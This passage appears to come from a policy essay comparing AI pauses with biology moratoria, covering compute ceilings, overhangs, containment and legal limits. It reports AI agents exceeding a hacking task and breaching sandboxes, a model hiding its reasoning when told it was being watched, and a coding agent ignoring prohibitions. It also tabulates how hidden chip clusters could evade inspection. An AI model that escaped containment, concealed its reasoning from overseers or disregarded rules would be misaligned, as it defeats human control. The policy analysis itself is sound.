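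Biologists kept to the 1974 halt despite their rivalry, but it was short and they were competing mainly for scientific credit. AI companies could therefore follow their example most easily with a short delay that has a fixed end.

Governments face the same problem as companies. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and argues that a country that drops its safety rules to move faster gains no lasting lead. Supporters of a race can reply that a country that stops alone will soon fall behind. Both inferences seem sound, and together they make agreement between countries more valuable for AI than for embryo editing, which does little harm across borders.

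### Leverage over private companies

So many virologists depend on federal grants that the American government could restrict gain-of-function research by refusing to fund it. Investors and customers pay for frontier AI, so a ban on federal funding would mostly affect universities, which might be doing some of the safety research, and would leave the largest training runs alone.

Licensing transfers better to AI research. Britain's fertility regulator binds private clinics as firmly as public ones, and an AI regulator could bind private and public labs equally if a legislature gave it the power. Governments also control access to advanced chips, which AI developers need and can buy from only a few suppliers.

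### What researchers could learn during a halt

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei has called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If he is right, safety researchers could learn a great deal during a halt on training stronger models. Rodriguez similarly points out that people could keep using and studying today's models during such a halt. Mirror biologists cannot do the same, because there is no mirror cell to study.

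But Amodei also thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from them, and in a few years someone may say the same about those of 2026. Some problems may appear only in more capable systems. Rodriguez reports that about half the time, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could tell that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. Researchers could hardly have studied this in a model that never noticed the tests.

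In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warned that research alone might take decades to produce a mature understanding of AI risks. He suggested that companies adopt rough safeguards early and revise them as they discover faults, much as they develop their products. They could do some of this with existing models, so his advice does not rule out a halt, but new models would be a harder test of the safeguards.

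The draft treaty's exit conditions face this difficulty. They might require that a research field has been solving alignment problems successfully for years, and that there is agreement its methods would work on superintelligence. During a halt, researchers could build that record only on weaker systems. Someone would then have to judge whether the results applied to superintelligence, as biologists who test a weakened strain must judge whether their results apply to the full-strength one.

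### Unused computing power

A halt on training could end with a sudden jump in capability. Suppose governments forbid larger training runs for two years, but companies double their stock of chips each year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. When the halt ends, a developer could train with

(2 × 3)² = 36

times as much effective computing power as before. People who work on AI policy call the unused capacity a compute overhang. Without the halt, the developer might have covered the same distance in eight quarterly steps, each multiplying effective computing power by about 1.6, and researchers could have studied a new model after each one.

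This is a serious objection to a short halt that covers only training and ends all at once, but it is weaker against other designs. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could not use them to train larger models, and algorithms would improve more slowly if researchers could not test ideas at full scale. If research on algorithms stopped as well, the factor of 36 would fall to 4. A regulator could also raise the ceiling in steps, much as NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA rules. Tripling it every six months would spread the increase over about two years.

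The chips also affect how quickly someone could break the agreement. Scher and colleagues would therefore let governments cap chip production, but they would leave existing chips in use because people benefit from current AI. They accept that a country could then leave the treaty and quickly train a forbidden system. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The biological halts offer little guidance here because no laboratory was building up the capacity to make a much more dangerous organism as soon as a halt ended.

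### Containment after the incidents of 2026

After Asilomar, biologists could continue most of their work in laboratories graded by danger. The closest equivalent in AI is a sandbox, a closed computing environment where a model can act without reaching outside systems. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were being tested on their hacking skills and went beyond their assigned task. OpenAI's controls failed again in September.

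An optimist could say that biological laboratories leak too, and that the two breaches show OpenAI used too low a grade of containment. OpenAI discovered both breaches, and engineers can build stronger sandboxes or disconnect the computers from every network.

Unlike bacteria, an agent trained to break into computers may search its sandbox for weak points, so a sandbox that held one model may not hold a more capable successor. The biologists at Asilomar could also plan to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, because a weak strain would still carry the DNA they wanted to study. A company cannot weaken an agent's hacking ability in the same way if it wants to measure or sell that ability.

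Isolation also conflicts with how companies use their models. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI systems doing research inside a laboratory have an insider's access to its most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised one could subtly influence the systems it helps to build. Cutting off that access would make the system safer but prevent much of the research.

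Containment gave biologists evidence as well as protection, because they could infer from experiments in a sealed laboratory how an organism would behave outside it. Good behaviour in a sandbox is weaker evidence of safety than a harmless result in a P4 laboratory, because an AI model, unlike a bacterium, might behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

The incidents are therefore strong evidence against relying on today's sandboxes, but they provide much less evidence about the risk of extinction. Amodei has used the Hugging Face attack to argue that more capable agents could do far greater damage. He thinks that within six to 12 months misaligned agents might be able to build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Although this is a forecast, a regulator could set a containment standard for that kind of harm now.

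### Research and code as speech

American courts have treated computer code as speech for some purposes. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government could not make the mathematician Daniel Bernstein get a licence before publishing encryption code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. It reasoned that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

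A limit on training would probably survive under that reasoning, because running thousands of chips for months is conduct, like running a laboratory experiment. A ban on publishing a better training method would be far more vulnerable, because it would restrict an idea before anyone had used it, the kind of restriction American judges distrust most. Model weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, fall between the two. Nobody can read them as an argument, so the claim that they are speech seems weaker than for source code, but the question is unsettled.

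Nuclear law offers the best precedent for stricter controls on publishing research. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the order was constitutional. Secrecy would also be harder to justify for algorithms than for weapon designs, because the same method can improve a weapon, a medical model or a translation program.

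### Moral aversion

Many people think it is wrong to choose a child's genes, however safe the technique becomes. That belief helps sustain prohibitions when there is little evidence of physical danger, and a scientist who breaks them can be disgraced rather than celebrated. Training an AI model involves no embryo or patient, and a company that builds the most capable one can expect to be admired.

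Two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to Rodriguez, and some people may feel that nobody has the right to create something that could rule over humanity. That objection could become as firm as the one to designing children. For now, opposition to AI seems to be mostly a worry about consequences, which people may abandon if the consequences fail to appear. The fear of recombinant DNA faded in this way. Support for a halt on AI may therefore depend more on recent incidents than support for the embryo laws does.

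### Applying the comparison to a compute ceiling

How well inspectors could enforce a ceiling on training compute depends on where governments set it. The table compares the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the amount used to train today's frontier models. It uses the drafters' views on finding hidden chips and the earlier assumption that each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

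| H100 chips in a hidden cluster | Could inspectors find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, it is hard to hide | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | With difficulty | 4 months | Over 300 years |

Governments could check a ceiling of 10²⁷ largely by watching big data centres, but that ceiling would allow everything companies have already built. The lower ceiling is more cautious but much harder to enforce, because a cluster that inspectors might miss could break it in under two weeks. The lower ceiling therefore depends on the draft's 16-chip limit for unmonitored clusters, which inspectors would enforce partly through sales records.

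Even perfect inspection of the chips would not detect better algorithms. At the rate of improvement assumed earlier, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about 5 after one year, and to less than one after three, to give the same protection. Governments would then have to monitor home computers, which the drafters consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. The chip limit therefore lasts only if the restriction on research also works, and that restriction is harder to verify and easier to challenge as a limit on speech.

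The 14-day rule on embryo research was useful for decades before scientists found a way around it. A compute ceiling that lasted five years might also be worth having if researchers used the time well.

### Applying it to a waiting period

Verifying Amodei's waiting period does not require satellites, because the model is already inside a known company. An evaluator with enough access could check when training finished, which people and programs used the model afterwards, and what they used it for, but outsiders could check almost none of this.

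The starting date is less clear than it is for an embryo. Fertilisation happens once, but developers can keep training a model while using unfinished versions of it. A company could use a nearly finished model for research and declare the training complete later. The rule would have to cover unfinished versions, or count from the first time anyone used the model for research.

The exemption for safety work would let through some of the benefit, since nobody could make a researcher forget a method that also makes the next model more capable. If the company sold access to the model during the wait, its customers could use it for their own AI research unless the rule also applied to them.

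An agency would also struggle to tell whether the wait had any effect. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much AI research is automated or how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments. METR's study of Anthropic shows that outsiders can estimate the speed-up if a company lets them in. But Hyperdimensional mentions sceptics who complained that the published version lacked rigour, partly because Anthropic had removed so much data from it.

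Finally, companies could enforce the wait in software by blocking the new model's access to research systems, which would be more reliable than telling staff and agents not to use it. Tech Trenches compares Anthropic's 14-day rule to the written rules that its author gives to coding agents, and one of those agents twice ignored a prohibition in capital letters. The wait would also be more useful if an agency had to examine the model before it ended, much as Japanese officials can review embryo research during a 60-day wait.

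### Harms that regulators can already measure

Some harms from AI no longer involve deep uncertainty, so a regulator could treat them like other industrial risks. Quartz (2026) reports that in June Anthropic asked Congress to require independent tests of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule would apply to companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending. The tests would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development.

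Ordinary regulation fits cyberattacks best, because testers can count how often a model breaks into a practice network and investigators can count real break-ins. Biological weapons are harder to regulate this way, because testers can measure whether a model helps with the steps of an attack but not how many people would attempt one. For both dangers, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends familiar protections, such as replacing old software in critical infrastructure and stockpiling protective equipment. It describes the equivalent plans for loss of control and automated research as "less developed".

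AI Snake Oil's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* would extend the ordinary approach to the whole field. It compares AI to electricity and the internet and recommends reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. It argues that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse. Resilience is worth building whether or not AI is a normal technology, but it does not address the concern of anyone who expects a disaster from which nobody could recover.

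Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress look for measures that would do little damage if the fears proved wrong. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they accept that slowing AI could delay cures and other large benefits, so they would prepare now and act only if automated research crossed a danger threshold. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with colleagues, explains that companies would then have reasons to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI. Their approach is closer to NIH's graded rules than to a moratorium, and it avoids stopping work that nobody considers dangerous.

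Someone still has to set the threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar gap in OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, which gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on measurement methods, thresholds or assessors. thezvi also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. Regulators can use ordinary methods for cyberattacks once they have tests they trust, but for loss of control they would still have to act without an estimate of its probability, as the biologists did in 1974.

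| Feature | What transfers to AI research | What does not | Degree of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line | A number that inspectors can check | A clean break between experiment and product | Low for embryo rules, higher for mirror life |
| Visibility | Inspection of large facilities | Any reliable way to detect new algorithms | High for large clusters, low for ideas |
| Actors and rewards | Restraint among a small group, if the halt is short | Restraint where there is little to gain | Partial |
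| Leverage | Licensing, and control of supplies | Funding prohibitions | High for licensing, low for funding |
| Learning | Study of existing, weaker systems | Confidence that the results apply to stronger ones | Partial |
| Unused capacity | Lifting limits in steps | Experience with stockpiled computing power | Low |
| Containment | Grades of safeguard matched to danger | Organisms that do not look for a way out | Low at present |
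| Speech | Limits on conduct, such as large training runs | Limits on publishing general methods | High for training, low for ideas |
| Moral aversion | Public support for caution | A widely shared belief that the act itself is wrong | Low, but it could change |
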